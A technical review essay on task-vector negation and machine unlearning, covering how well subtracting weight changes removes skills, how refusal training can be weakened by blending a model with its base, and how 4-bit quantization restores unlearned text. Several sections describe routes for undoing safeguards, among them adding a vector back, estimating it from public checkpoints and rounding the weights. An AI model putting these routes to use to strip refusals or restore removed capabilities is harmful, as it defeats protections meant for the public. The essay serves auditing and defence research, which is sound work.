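Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave the name "weight disentanglement" to the condition under which task vectors do not interfere with one another. For a single subtraction, it requires that

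f(x; θ − λτ) = f(x; θ) for every input x outside the unwanted task

where f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, analyse this condition with an approximation that holds for small changes:

f(x; θ − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ) − λ τ·g(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output, which measures how much the output changes when each weight changes. The subtraction doesn't change the output for an input x if τ·g(x) is zero. Suppose τ = (2, 1). If an input has gradient (1, −2), its output stays the same, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. If an input has gradient (0, 1), its output falls by λ.

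Liu and colleagues prove that, under this approximation, the condition holds if the model uses entirely separate internal features for different tasks. They acknowledge that real models rarely do. Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning that produces the vector. The penalty pushes the columns of each layer's weight change toward right angles with one another, which also tends to put the vectors for different tasks at right angles.

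OrthoReg's benefit depends on the kind of fine-tuning. On the largest CLIP model tested, when fine-tuning changed only the attention layers, OrthoReg lowered the accuracy left after negation from 24.9% to 14.7%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by one point. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the accuracy left after negation only from 18.1% to 16.3%. The 2023 remedy, which fine-tunes a linear approximation of the model, reached 8.4%, but it can double memory use and make training two to three times slower.

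ImageNet was the only control task in these negation tests. Its average score over a thousand kinds of object could hide the loss of a particular skill, so a stricter test would check many separate skills after each subtraction.

### An audit of robot policies

In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used a policy that had learned ten simulated kitchen skills from the LIBERO-Goal benchmark. For each skill, they trained a separate expert from a shared starting model, subtracted the starting model's weights from the expert's, and then subtracted that difference from the ten-skill policy's weights. They ran each edited policy 20 times on every skill. Complete runs matter because a small early error changes what the robot sees next, and the errors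 can build up.

They counted a skill as suppressed if its success rate fell to 20% or less, and an edit as selective if the other nine skills still succeeded at least 40% of the time on average. At full strength, the ten edits divided as follows:

- Five were selective: opening the middle drawer, putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, opening the top drawer and putting a bowl inside, pushing the plate to the front of the stove, and putting the cream cheese in the bowl.
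- Three failed to suppress their target. Putting the bowl on the stove and turning on the stove still succeeded every time, and putting the bowl on the cabinet succeeded 30% of the time.
- Two suppressed everything. Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the plate, or for putting the wine bottle on the rack, reduced all ten skills to 0%.

The 40% threshold is lenient, since an edit that destroys half of the policy's other abilities can still pass. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a strength for each of the five selective edits and tested them again from starting positions they had not used to make that choice. In the table, control retention is the edited policy's success rate on the other nine skills as a share of the unedited policy's rate.

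| Removed skill | Strength | Target successes | Mean control retention | Success on the worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Bowl in the top drawer | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

Mean retention was 52%, and four of the five edits eliminated at least one unrelated skill. The usable range of strengths can be narrow, as the last row shows. At strength 1.0, the cream cheese edit left the target at 15% and retained 64% of the controls. Raising the strength to 1.25 eliminated the target, but also almost everything else.

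A random change of the same size lowered success on the drawer skill from 100% to 75%, while the task vector lowered it to 0%, so the direction of the edit matters. But the random change also reduced success on the top-drawer skill from 95% to 40%. Some of the harm to the control skills may therefore come from the size of the edit rather than from any link between the skills. Adding the drawer vector instead of subtracting it also halved success at opening the drawer. Moving the weights either way along this vector seems to harm the policy, though subtraction does more damage.

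The results also complicate the argument for making vectors perpendicular. The edits often damaged other skills even though the ten vectors were already almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.011. Across 56 pairs of skills, the cosine between two vectors had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much subtracting one vector harmed the other skill. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradient on a task's inputs points roughly the same way as that task's vector, which would make the angle between vectors a proxy for interference. That assumption may fail here, or the edits may be too large for an approximation based on small changes.

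Selectivity was even weaker outside the original setting. A larger policy, OpenVLA-7B, lost all three of the skills suitable for the test, and the controls succeeded only about half the time. On two other groups of tasks, where the skills share movements or intermediate steps, the controls averaged 6% and 12% success. Removing several skills at once also failed. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two vectors at reduced strength, success on the remaining skills fell to 10%, and with three or more vectors, success on every skill fell to zero. A developer could not rely on subtracting one vector per ability to remove a list of dangerous abilities.

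### Whether the skill was still there

After the edit, the skill appeared to be gone in behavioural tests: the policy failed to open the drawer even when the researchers reworded the instruction in three ways that the unedited policy understood. They then fine-tuned the edited policy on drawer opening, along with a base policy that had never learned it. After 250 steps, the edited policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and the base policy in none.

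Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that negation masks the skill, though they note that it is a single probe on one skill and one training run. The comparison also calls for caution, because the base policy seems to be the shared starting model, which had not learned the other nine skills either. A policy that can already push plates and lift bowls might learn to open a drawer faster than one that has learned none of these skills. To compare removal methods, the researchers had trained a policy on only the other nine skills, and fine-tuning that policy would have separated leftover knowledge of the drawer from general practice with the robot. Without that comparison, the large gap makes suppression likely but does not measure how much of the skill survived.

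### Adding the vector back

Someone who has the task vector does not need to fine-tune anything, because addition cancels the subtraction:

(θ − ατ) + ατ = θ

Wang and colleagues checked this on their policy. In 32-bit arithmetic, all 1.25 billion weights they compared returned exactly to their old values. In the 16-bit format the policy normally runs in, about 8.5% of the weights differed from their old values, by at most 0.001.

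Because adding τ back exactly reverses the removal, the removal protects against someone who has the treated model only while τ stays secret. A developer who publishes both the treated model and τ has in effect published the original model. The exact reversal is not, however, evidence of suppression.

Restoring a skill may not require the whole vector. Pushing the plate succeeded 0% of the time after a full-strength subtraction and 100% of the time after a subtraction at strength 0.75. Since (θ − τ) + 0.25τ = θ − 0.75τ, adding back a quarter of the vector would have restored the skill completely. The drawer skill would have needed more of the vector, because its success rate was still 0% at strength 0.75 and only 55% at strength 0.5.

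An approximate vector could be enough for the same reason. If an estimate has a cosine of c with the true vector, adding the best multiple of it leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the edit in place, which is 44% for a cosine of 0.9 and 87% for a cosine of 0.5. Even the rougher estimate could cancel a quarter of the edit. An addition half as long as τ would do this, while introducing an unrelated change 0.43 times as long as τ. The policy kept most of its success on three of four skills after a random change more than twice that size. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and an edited policy may tolerate extra changes less well than an intact one.

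There is also evidence that a good estimate is hard to get. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer expert three times with the same settings. Subtracting the three resulting vectors at the same strength left the skill at 0%, 70% and 5%. A vector from a more restricted form of fine-tuning left it at 95%. Someone who repeats the developer's training might therefore get a much less effective vector, although these tests measured how well each vector removes a skill, not how well it restores one.

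Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, show that one can estimate the weight change to subtract without the original training data. They worked with image classifiers that had learned from mislabelled pictures or had acquired a backdoor. They fine-tuned each classifier on new pictures with the same kind of fault, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change. This nearly eliminated the backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

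An attacker who tried to restore the capability by adding the vector back would gain little from the arithmetic. Fine-tuning a treated model on examples of the missing capability already produces the treated model plus the estimated vector, so adding that vector is equivalent to a relearning attack. The arithmetic offers something new only when the vector comes from a different model.

### Negation across different models

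Ordinary task vectors cannot move between models with different architectures, because their weights do not correspond. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, get around this by recording what fine-tuning does to a model's outputs. Their method works on models like CLIP, which turn pictures and text prompts into lists of numbers and measure the similarity between them. For a set of pictures x_i and prompts p_j, they compute

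D_ij = similarity after fine-tuning − similarity before fine-tuning

The table D records how much fine-tuning changes the similarity between each picture and each prompt. It has one row per picture and one column per prompt, whatever the model's size or design. If fine-tuning raises the similarity between a satellite picture and the prompt "a photo of a river" from 0.20 to 0.28, the entry for that pair is 0.08. To remove the task from a second model, the method reverses the signs in D and solves for a change to that model's last layer that produces roughly the reversed shifts.

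Over 240 combinations of task, source model and target model, subtracting the source model's table from the target model lowered accuracy on the removed task by 35.2 points, from 61.0% to 25.8%. Accuracy on the two control tasks fell by 4.5 points for CIFAR-100 and 6.7 for ImageNet. At half strength, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the removed task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Using the target model's own table lowered accuracy on the removed task by about as much, with roughly half the loss on the controls. The transfer worked even though tables for the same task from different models had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47.

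For most of the model families tested, this removal can only be suppression, because the edit multiplies the last layer by a matrix and leaves every earlier layer unchanged. All the features that the original model used to recognise the pictures remain, and a new last layer could use them again. Park and Cho also tried fitting small changes throughout the image encoder. This harmed the controls less but also removed less of the task, 26.0 points instead of 34.5 on the same 48 combinations. They did not test either version for relearning.

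The same method can add a task. When Park and Cho combined tables for two tasks from two other models, accuracy on those tasks rose by 18.1 and 11.6 points. They acknowledge that making capabilities easier to transfer also makes undesirable ones easier to transfer. It seems that keeping τ secret would not fully protect a model of this kind, because someone with a different model that can do the task could build a substitute. This is an inference, since Park and Cho added tasks only to untreated models and did not try to restore a task that negation had removed.

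An auditor trying this restoration would still need to compare the result with a retrained reference, because the table brings in information from a model that has the capability. The method also requires suitable pictures and a list of class names. It is unclear whether anything similar would work for dangerous knowledge in a language model, which is not a choice among fixed labels.

### Newer removal methods

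Two newer methods try to make the subtracted vector more precise. Tang and colleagues argue that plain negation causes damage because a vector from fine-tuning on the forget set overlaps with directions that retained data also use. Their method, Unmerge, uses the inputs each layer receives from the forget set and the retain set to build a vector along the main forget-set directions, shrinking the parts that the two sets share. In a test of removing five related classes from a pretrained image classifier, plain negation left 2.3% accuracy on those classes and 72.8% on test pictures from the others. The best version of Unmerge left 0.1% and 79.3%, close to the 0% and 80.5% of a retrained classifier.

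Unmerge still ends by subtracting a vector, so anyone who has that vector can reverse it exactly by adding it back. The main experiments measure accuracy, privacy and similarity to retraining, not relearning. However, a simple classifier trained on the treated models' internal features could still recognise the forgotten classes, for Unmerge and every other approximate method tested. Tang and colleagues also found that blocking the forgotten classes at the output of an untreated model matched retraining on their main score and privacy test, so those two measures cannot be used to distinguish removing a capability from blocking its output.

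*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Model State Arithmetic, which takes a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set, fine-tunes it on that set, and subtracts the resulting vector from the final model. The reasoning is that a model already trained on the forget set changes little when trained on it again, so a vector taken from the final model is a poor estimate of what the model first learned.

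On the RESTOR benchmark, training on false documents had lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on questions about real people and things from 64.8% to 44.3%. Subtracting a vector computed from the final model left accuracy at 44.5%, while subtracting one computed from the checkpoint just before the false documents raised it to 64.0%. This is unusually good evidence of a precise edit, because damage alone could not restore correct answers. On TOFU, the checkpoint method resembled the retrained model more closely than plain negation did, but its answers matched the retrained model's on fewer than half of the questions about forgotten authors.

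The main experiments of Rezaei and colleagues do not test whether fine-tuning brings the forgotten material back, but they suggest that the vector would be hard to keep secret for some open models. On TOFU, vectors from checkpoints hundreds of billions of training tokens earlier worked about as well as those from the last checkpoint before the model saw the material, and the developers of the OLMo and Pythia models publish such earlier checkpoints. Anyone with one of these checkpoints and similar data could compute a comparable vector and add it to the treated model. Whether that would restore the material is untested. Restoring it may be harder than removing it, since even an imprecise vector can easily break a memory, while rebuilding one takes a fairly accurate vector.

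## Moving a safety-tuned model toward its base model

Refusal training, unlike unlearning, is not usually meant to remove knowledge. The weights from before refusal training are also easier to get than those from before unlearning, because developers of open models often publish the base model. Anyone can then move the safety-tuned model back toward its base.

Moving a safety-tuned model all the way back produces its base model, which follows instructions poorly. The concern is that a model moved only partway might still follow instructions but no longer refuse harmful ones. Whether this is possible depends on what the difference between the two models' weights contains. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) points out that common training methods teach helpfulness and harmlessness together, so subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives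 a mixture of both.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three base models, with no training beyond pretraining, already refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. When they switched off a small set of units in the feed-forward layers, refusals on a second set of harmful requests fell almost to zero. Switching off the same number of random units had much less effect, but this is a weak control because the researchers had chosen the first set by searching for units whose removal makes the model comply. Still, some refusal seems to come from pretraining, and undoing all the later training would not remove it.

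### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how reliably chat models refuse harmful requests after their weights are changed. They moved the weights of four open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At each step they made 80 harmful requests and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

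The models kept refusing when their weights were close to the released ones, in a region Peng and colleagues call the "safety basin". Outside it, refusal collapsed almost at once. Scores on maths, history and policy questions instead declined gradually as soon as the weights moved away from the released ones. The models still wrote fluently where attacks succeeded, so a general breakdown does not fully explain the collapse. Peng and colleagues also found a flat region around the chat model on the straight line between Llama 2's base and chat models.

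A scoring rule that counts each answer as either a refusal or an attack makes the score for a single request change abruptly. But if the model stopped refusing each request at a different distance, the refusal rate over 80 requests would fall gradually. A steep fall means that the model stops refusing most requests at about the same distance, which suggests that these refusals depend on a shared mechanism.

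The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's message. Peng and colleagues scored each basin by subtracting the attack success rate from 100 and averaging the result over the models they sampled. An early version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one. An auditor comparing two models should therefore use the same system prompt for both.

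Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's refusals, often stopped working after a slight change to the weights of the model they were designed against. An auditor who reuses old jailbreaks on a blended model could therefore see them fail and wrongly conclude that the model is safer.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the basin score predicts how badly harmful fine-tuning will damage a model, but the evidence is thin. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and the chat model Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 85% to 95% of the time on Llama 2 and 89% to 97% on Vicuna. The score ranked the models correctly, but there were only two, and both had lost nearly all their refusals.

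In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared moving a model's weights along the line between the base and safety-tuned models with moving them in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, rather than in random directions. The model still refused after fairly large moves along the line, but quickly stopped refusing when moved in the harmful direction. The researchers describe the region where refusal holds as a narrow basin, long in one direction and tight in others.

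The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the line between the models, with an average cosine of 0.0006, so a model can lose its refusals without moving noticeably closer to its base. Yang and colleagues also take the small cosine as a sign that the line encodes safety. But almost any two directions in a space with this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a small cosine is not specific to harmful training.

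Yang and colleagues turned the idea into a defence that penalises movement away from the line during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples. After standard fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of malicious requests on average, compared with 4.1% with the penalty. Accuracy on the intended task was about the same. Since nearly every possible change is perpendicular to the line, the penalty works much like a limit on total movement. Either distance alone or direction could therefore explain the result.

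### What safety training changes

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of how refusal can change without much effect on other behaviour. They built an artificial language in which every instruction combines an operation with an object, because often only the combination is unsafe. For example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small language models to follow these instructions, then used three methods to teach the models to give an empty answer to unsafe combinations.

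Safety training changed a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, which added ΔWx to the output for an input x. This term was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones, and it pointed mostly in directions where W produces little output. Safety training therefore suppressed the old computation rather than erasing it, by adding a signal that separates unsafe inputs from safe ones.

Moving the weights between their values before and after safety training changed the models' behaviour mainly on unsafe inputs, as this account predicts. Extrapolating past the safety-tuned model strengthened refusal and made models trained with the weakest of the three methods more resistant to jailbreaks, without harming performance on safe inputs. The account also explains why jailbreaks work. Successful ones produced activations that resembled those of safe inputs, so the added term stayed small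 and the model processed them as it had before safety training.

Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3. They compared the base version of each model with its chat version. The two versions also differ in training to follow instructions, so this comparison is weaker evidence about safety training itself.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which weights make a model refuse harmful requests. They copied parts of a safety-tuned model into a matching model without the safety training and counted how many requests it then refused. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama. For each test they selected 30 harmful requests that the safety-tuned model refused and its counterpart answered. The table shows how many of these the counterpart refused after receiving all the feed-forward (MLP) weights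 or all the attention weights.

| Test set | Qwen pair, feed-forward | Qwen pair, attention | Llama pair, feed-forward | Llama pair, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. In a larger check on the Qwen pair, the feed-forward weights gave 61 refusals out of 100 and the attention weights gave 8. But the feed-forward layers contain about four times as many weights as the attention layers in the Llama model and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. Part of the difference may reflect how many weights Zong and colleagues replaced, and a fairer comparison would copy equal numbers from each.

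Copying the feed-forward weights also caused unwanted refusals. In the larger check, the Qwen model with copied feed-forward weights refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, while the model with copied attention weights refused 2. An auditor who counts only refusals of harmful requests would miss this problem.

Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward layers in groups and found that the effects were not additive. For the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, the eight groups produced three refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. They also ran six sequences in which they added whichever group helped most at each step, and in five of them, adding a group sometimes reduced refusals. On SGXSTest, the Llama model went from eight refusals with six groups to four with seven.

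One possible reason is that models implement refusal redundantly. Yu and colleagues found several small sets of units in the same model that could each produce refusals alone, although the sets shared only about a quarter of their members. Whatever the cause, we can't assume the transplant results hold in reverse. Zong and colleagues added refusal to a model that lacked it, and a group of layers that adds many refusals there may not be one whose loss would do the most damage in a safety-tuned model.

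### Adding safety back after fine-tuning

Developers can also use the weight difference between a safer and a less safe model for defence. Fine-tuning a safety-tuned model on harmless data, such as maths problems or general instructions, often weakens its refusals. Bhardwaj and colleagues repair this by adding a "safety vector", a scaled weight change that makes the model safer. Subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's would also capture helpfulness, so they made an unsafe copy of the chat model and subtracted its weights instead.

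The repair was tested on versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on maths. On three existing sets of harmful questions, it reduced the average share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% for models with a small trained add-on, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models with all their weights fine-tuned. Performance on the intended tasks fell by about 2.4% and 0.5% respectively. The repair was less complete in other languages. On Vietnamese questions, harmful answers from the models with an add-on fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, still above the chat model's 10.2% before fine-tuning.

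Later work tries to make the repair more precise. *LSSF* (2026) argues that a safety vector also contains a component that suppresses general ability, and keeps only a few directions related to safety. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trains a separate model to translate unsafe weights into safer ones. The training objective compares weights rather than answers, so it targets safe behaviour only indirectly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the safety-tuned model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned weights. It reports that refusal directions carry over between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

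Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of repair under the same conditions in *SafeTune*. They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than before. The size of the drop was hard to predict from the data. Training on code lowered one model's refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points and another's by 64.5. The table shows average refusal rates on seven tests for four of these models. It includes the unlearning method NPO, which Seth and colleagues used here to train models away from harmful answers.

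| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With safety vector | With NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector did best after the mildest damage, but there it made the model refuse far more often than before fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues had computed the vector from extra safety training of the released model, which would explain the excess. The averages do not count refusals of harmless requests, so a higher average is not necessarily an improvement. In the other three cases, the vector recovered 68% to 84% of the loss. NPO reached higher refusal rates, but it requires further training and a set of harmful examples.

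A general safety vector may also miss a specialised problem. In a case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Repairing its weights raised its refusal rate for general harmful requests from 87.5% to 93.5%, above the 91.5% before fine-tuning. Yet the repaired model still cited characteristics such as sex or religion to justify decisions in 91.7% of its answers to a fair-lending test, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning.

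All these repairs assume that safety occupies its own part of the weight difference. Seth and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this because they found no linear split between safety updates and updates for other abilities. The Song and Zheng survey describes LED-Merging, a merging method that tries to limit conflicts between these updates by locating the units important for each purpose and keeping conflicting updates apart.

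### Whether averaging with the base restores lost abilities

Post-training, which follows pretraining, can also remove some of a model's earlier knowledge. Averaging the model with its base may not restore that knowledge. This matters for an audit too, because a blend that has lost its refusals is informative only if it still works.

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *MergeBench*. They fine-tuned eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, separately on each of five skills, including maths, coding and safety, then merged the five resulting versions of each model. The merged models kept more of the base model's general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation ability than models trained on all five skills together.

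The arithmetic helps to explain why. The plain average of five specialists is

(1/5) Σ (θ_base + τᵢ) = θ_base + (1/5)(τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + τ₄ + τ₅)

so each specialist's task vector enters at only a fifth of its strength, and the merged model stays close to the base. He and colleagues found that smaller coefficients led to less forgetting, as did methods that change only a small share of the weights.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, reached a less encouraging result. They count a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards. Some of these changes come from lucky guesses, so they subtract the share that guessing would produce on a test with k options:

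F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Here a is the model's accuracy. If a model scores 70% both times on questions with four options, guessing alone would change 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

Harmon and colleagues averaged each of three models of about 7 billion parameters with the checkpoint from which its post-training had started. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, mixing in even a little of the earlier checkpoint made performance worse, severely for OpenThinker3. OpenThinker, an earlier model in the same series, improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate number of answers. The researchers suspect that their models' weights moved farther during post-training than is usual in merging studies. They also note that they combined only two checkpoints, while other researchers often merge eight or more.

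He and colleagues used average scores to compare merged models with models trained on several skills at once, while Harmon and colleagues compared each blend with the post-trained model, question by question. A blend can recover some old answers while losing others, which an average would partly hide. Some apparent forgetting may also be a failure to give the answer in the required form. For example, Harmon and colleagues saw specialised coding models put their answers inside program code, and a blend of two models that format answers differently might do something similar.

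Weight drift could explain much of the remaining disagreement, because models whose weights are farther apart can have higher loss barriers between them. In work by He and colleagues, merging worked better when the specialists came from instruction-tuned models, and they suggest that the longer shared training kept the specialists closer together. Harmon and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which averaging did reduce the forgetting caused by training on human feedback.

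Nobody has shown that drift is the cause. A direct test would save checkpoints throughout a long post-training run, average each one with the starting model and score every blend the same way. If drift is responsible, averaging should help early in the run and do harm later. The test should also measure the distance and loss barrier between each checkpoint and the starting model, since a model can move far from its starting weights without leaving its basin.

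Blends of a heavily post-trained model and its base may not work, and this possibility matters more as post-training grows. Much of the evidence on the safety basin comes from chat models released in 2023 and 2024, whereas Harmon and colleagues describe current pipelines as having many stages, often with amounts of data comparable to early pretraining. If blends don't work, a public base model would be less useful to an attacker, but a failed audit would also be harder to interpret. When a blend cannot answer ordinary questions, its failure to answer dangerous ones is no evidence that the model's refusals are hard to undo.

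## Recovery when the original weights are not available

Developers who use unlearning to remove a capability usually keep the original model private. Someone who downloads only the treated model can still round its weights, add noise to them or average them with the weights of related models. If the developer has released several models that descend from the original, outsiders may even be able to reconstruct it.

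Rounding and noise are especially informative for an auditor because neither adds anything from a model that has the capability. If forgotten text comes back after rounding, the treated weights must have contained it. Averaging and reconstruction use other models, so recovery through them is weaker evidence that the capability was only suppressed.

### Rounding to lower precision

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. In its simplest form, it divides a block of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. With N bits, the size of a step is

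step = (largest weight in the block, ignoring sign) / 2^(N−1)

so a 4-bit step is 16 times as large as an 8-bit step. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, which gives a 4-bit step of 0.1. If unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both values round to 0.3, and the 4-bit model contains no trace of the change. The 8-bit step is 0.00625, so the old and new values round to about 0.319 and 0.288, and the change survives.

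Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether rounding the weights brings back forgotten text. They first treated the models with gradient ascent or NPO, with and without protection for the retain set. The table shows some of their results on the news articles in MUSE. Its NPO model had the same retain-set protection as GradDiff.

| Model | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 4-bit | Knowledge, full precision | Knowledge, 4-bit |
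|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After 4-bit rounding, the NPO model was almost the same as the rounded original. Its score on retained knowledge also rose from 38.6 to 48.2, the same as the rounded original's. The retrained reference barely changed, so rounding does not produce the missing text by itself. On Kaleem's scale for placing a model between a reference and the original, the 4-bit NPO model had recovered 94% of the recitation. Rounding did not undo gradient ascent alone, but only because gradient ascent had destroyed the model. Eight-bit rounding changed little. Two other 4-bit methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave similar results to simple 4-bit rounding.

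Zhang and colleagues report that methods with retain-set protection kept on average 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The 83% needs some care because rounding also damages the original model. For one method on the Harry Potter books, they report a rise from 13% to 89%, where the 89% is a share of the rounded original's score. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, divide by the full-precision original's score instead and get a rise from 13% to 54% on the news articles. Their baseline scores are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so this is a different calculation rather than a replication.

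### Why rounding undoes some removals

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the small size of the edits. Developers unlearn with small training steps and penalise damage to the retain set, so the treated weights stay close to the original ones and round to the same values. *QUAIL* (2026) says only that a change of less than half a rounding step is likely, but not certain, to disappear. In the example above, a weight that moves from 0.26 to 0.23 crosses the boundary at 0.25, so its rounded value drops from 0.3 to 0.2.

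These crossings are a problem for the simple explanation. Suppose unlearning lowers 100 weights by 0.03 each, and their starting values are spread evenly between the steps. About 30 of them will cross a boundary and drop by 0.1, for a total change of 3.0, the same as before rounding. An edit spread over many weights should therefore survive on average, even if each change is much smaller than a step.

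*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces much of the recovery after 4-bit quantization to an earlier rounding error in the unlearning code, which stored the weights in bfloat16 during training. Near 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0005 apart, while a typical unlearning step was about 0.00001. Five hundred steps in one direction should move a weight by 0.005, but rounding removes each step before the next, so the weight never moves. Near zero, the values are much closer together, and the steps register. As a result, 83% to 95% of the weights stayed frozen, and almost all the changes fell on weights smaller than about 0.004. Some 4-bit formats round all such weights to zero or nearly zero, which erases the edit.

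To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the training code rounded. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve small steps on average. After ten passes of NPO on the news articles, 4-bit recitation was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding. Both models had unlearned to an unnatural extreme by then, so the researchers also stopped training earlier. In those models, quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised recitation from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary rounding, and from 10.8 to 12.8 with stochastic rounding. A second set of training runs gave the same pattern at all 30 checkpoints tested.

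In another experiment, Yuan and Yuan avoided bfloat16 by unlearning TOFU facts in 32-bit arithmetic, and let only 9% of the weights change. Rounding to 4 bits raised the forget score by 26 points when these were the weights nearest zero, but lowered it slightly when they were random or large weights. On a 7-billion-parameter model, restricting the edit in this way reproduced only part of the recovery, so the size of the changes also matters.

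Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They plot the forget loss around a treated model and find a sharp minimum, so rounding would be just one of many small disturbances that can undo the forgetting. The stochastic rounding experiments are evidence against this as the main cause, because those models went through the same 4-bit rounding and recovered little. However, those models might also have ended up in a flatter region, which Yuan and Yuan do not report checking.

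The two explanations lead to different repairs. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning and update only selected layers. This lowered the NPO model's 4-bit recitation from 33.2 to 21.8, close to the retrained reference, but also lowered its retained knowledge from 48.2 to 37.2. Zhang and colleagues use larger training steps on selected parts of the model. On the Harry Potter books, this reduced 4-bit recitation after NPO from 66.0 to 0.0. This method may work partly because larger steps are not lost in bfloat16. Yuan and Yuan found that doubling the step size nearly eliminated one form of 4-bit recovery even with ordinary rounding.

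### How general the rounding result is

Five of the seven public unlearning codebases that Yuan and Yuan checked use the faulty rounding by default on a single processor. One of them switches to more precise storage when running on several processors, so the same removal can pass or fail depending on the hardware. The result also depends on the 4-bit format. One common method brought back little text when each small group of weights had its own step size, but recitation rose by 10 points when a whole row shared one. Deleting a model's smallest weights, another way to compress it, can also bring back forgotten facts. After this deletion, a Gemma 4 model that had been unlearned with NPO scored 60.1% on the forget set, compared with 62.1% for the original model.

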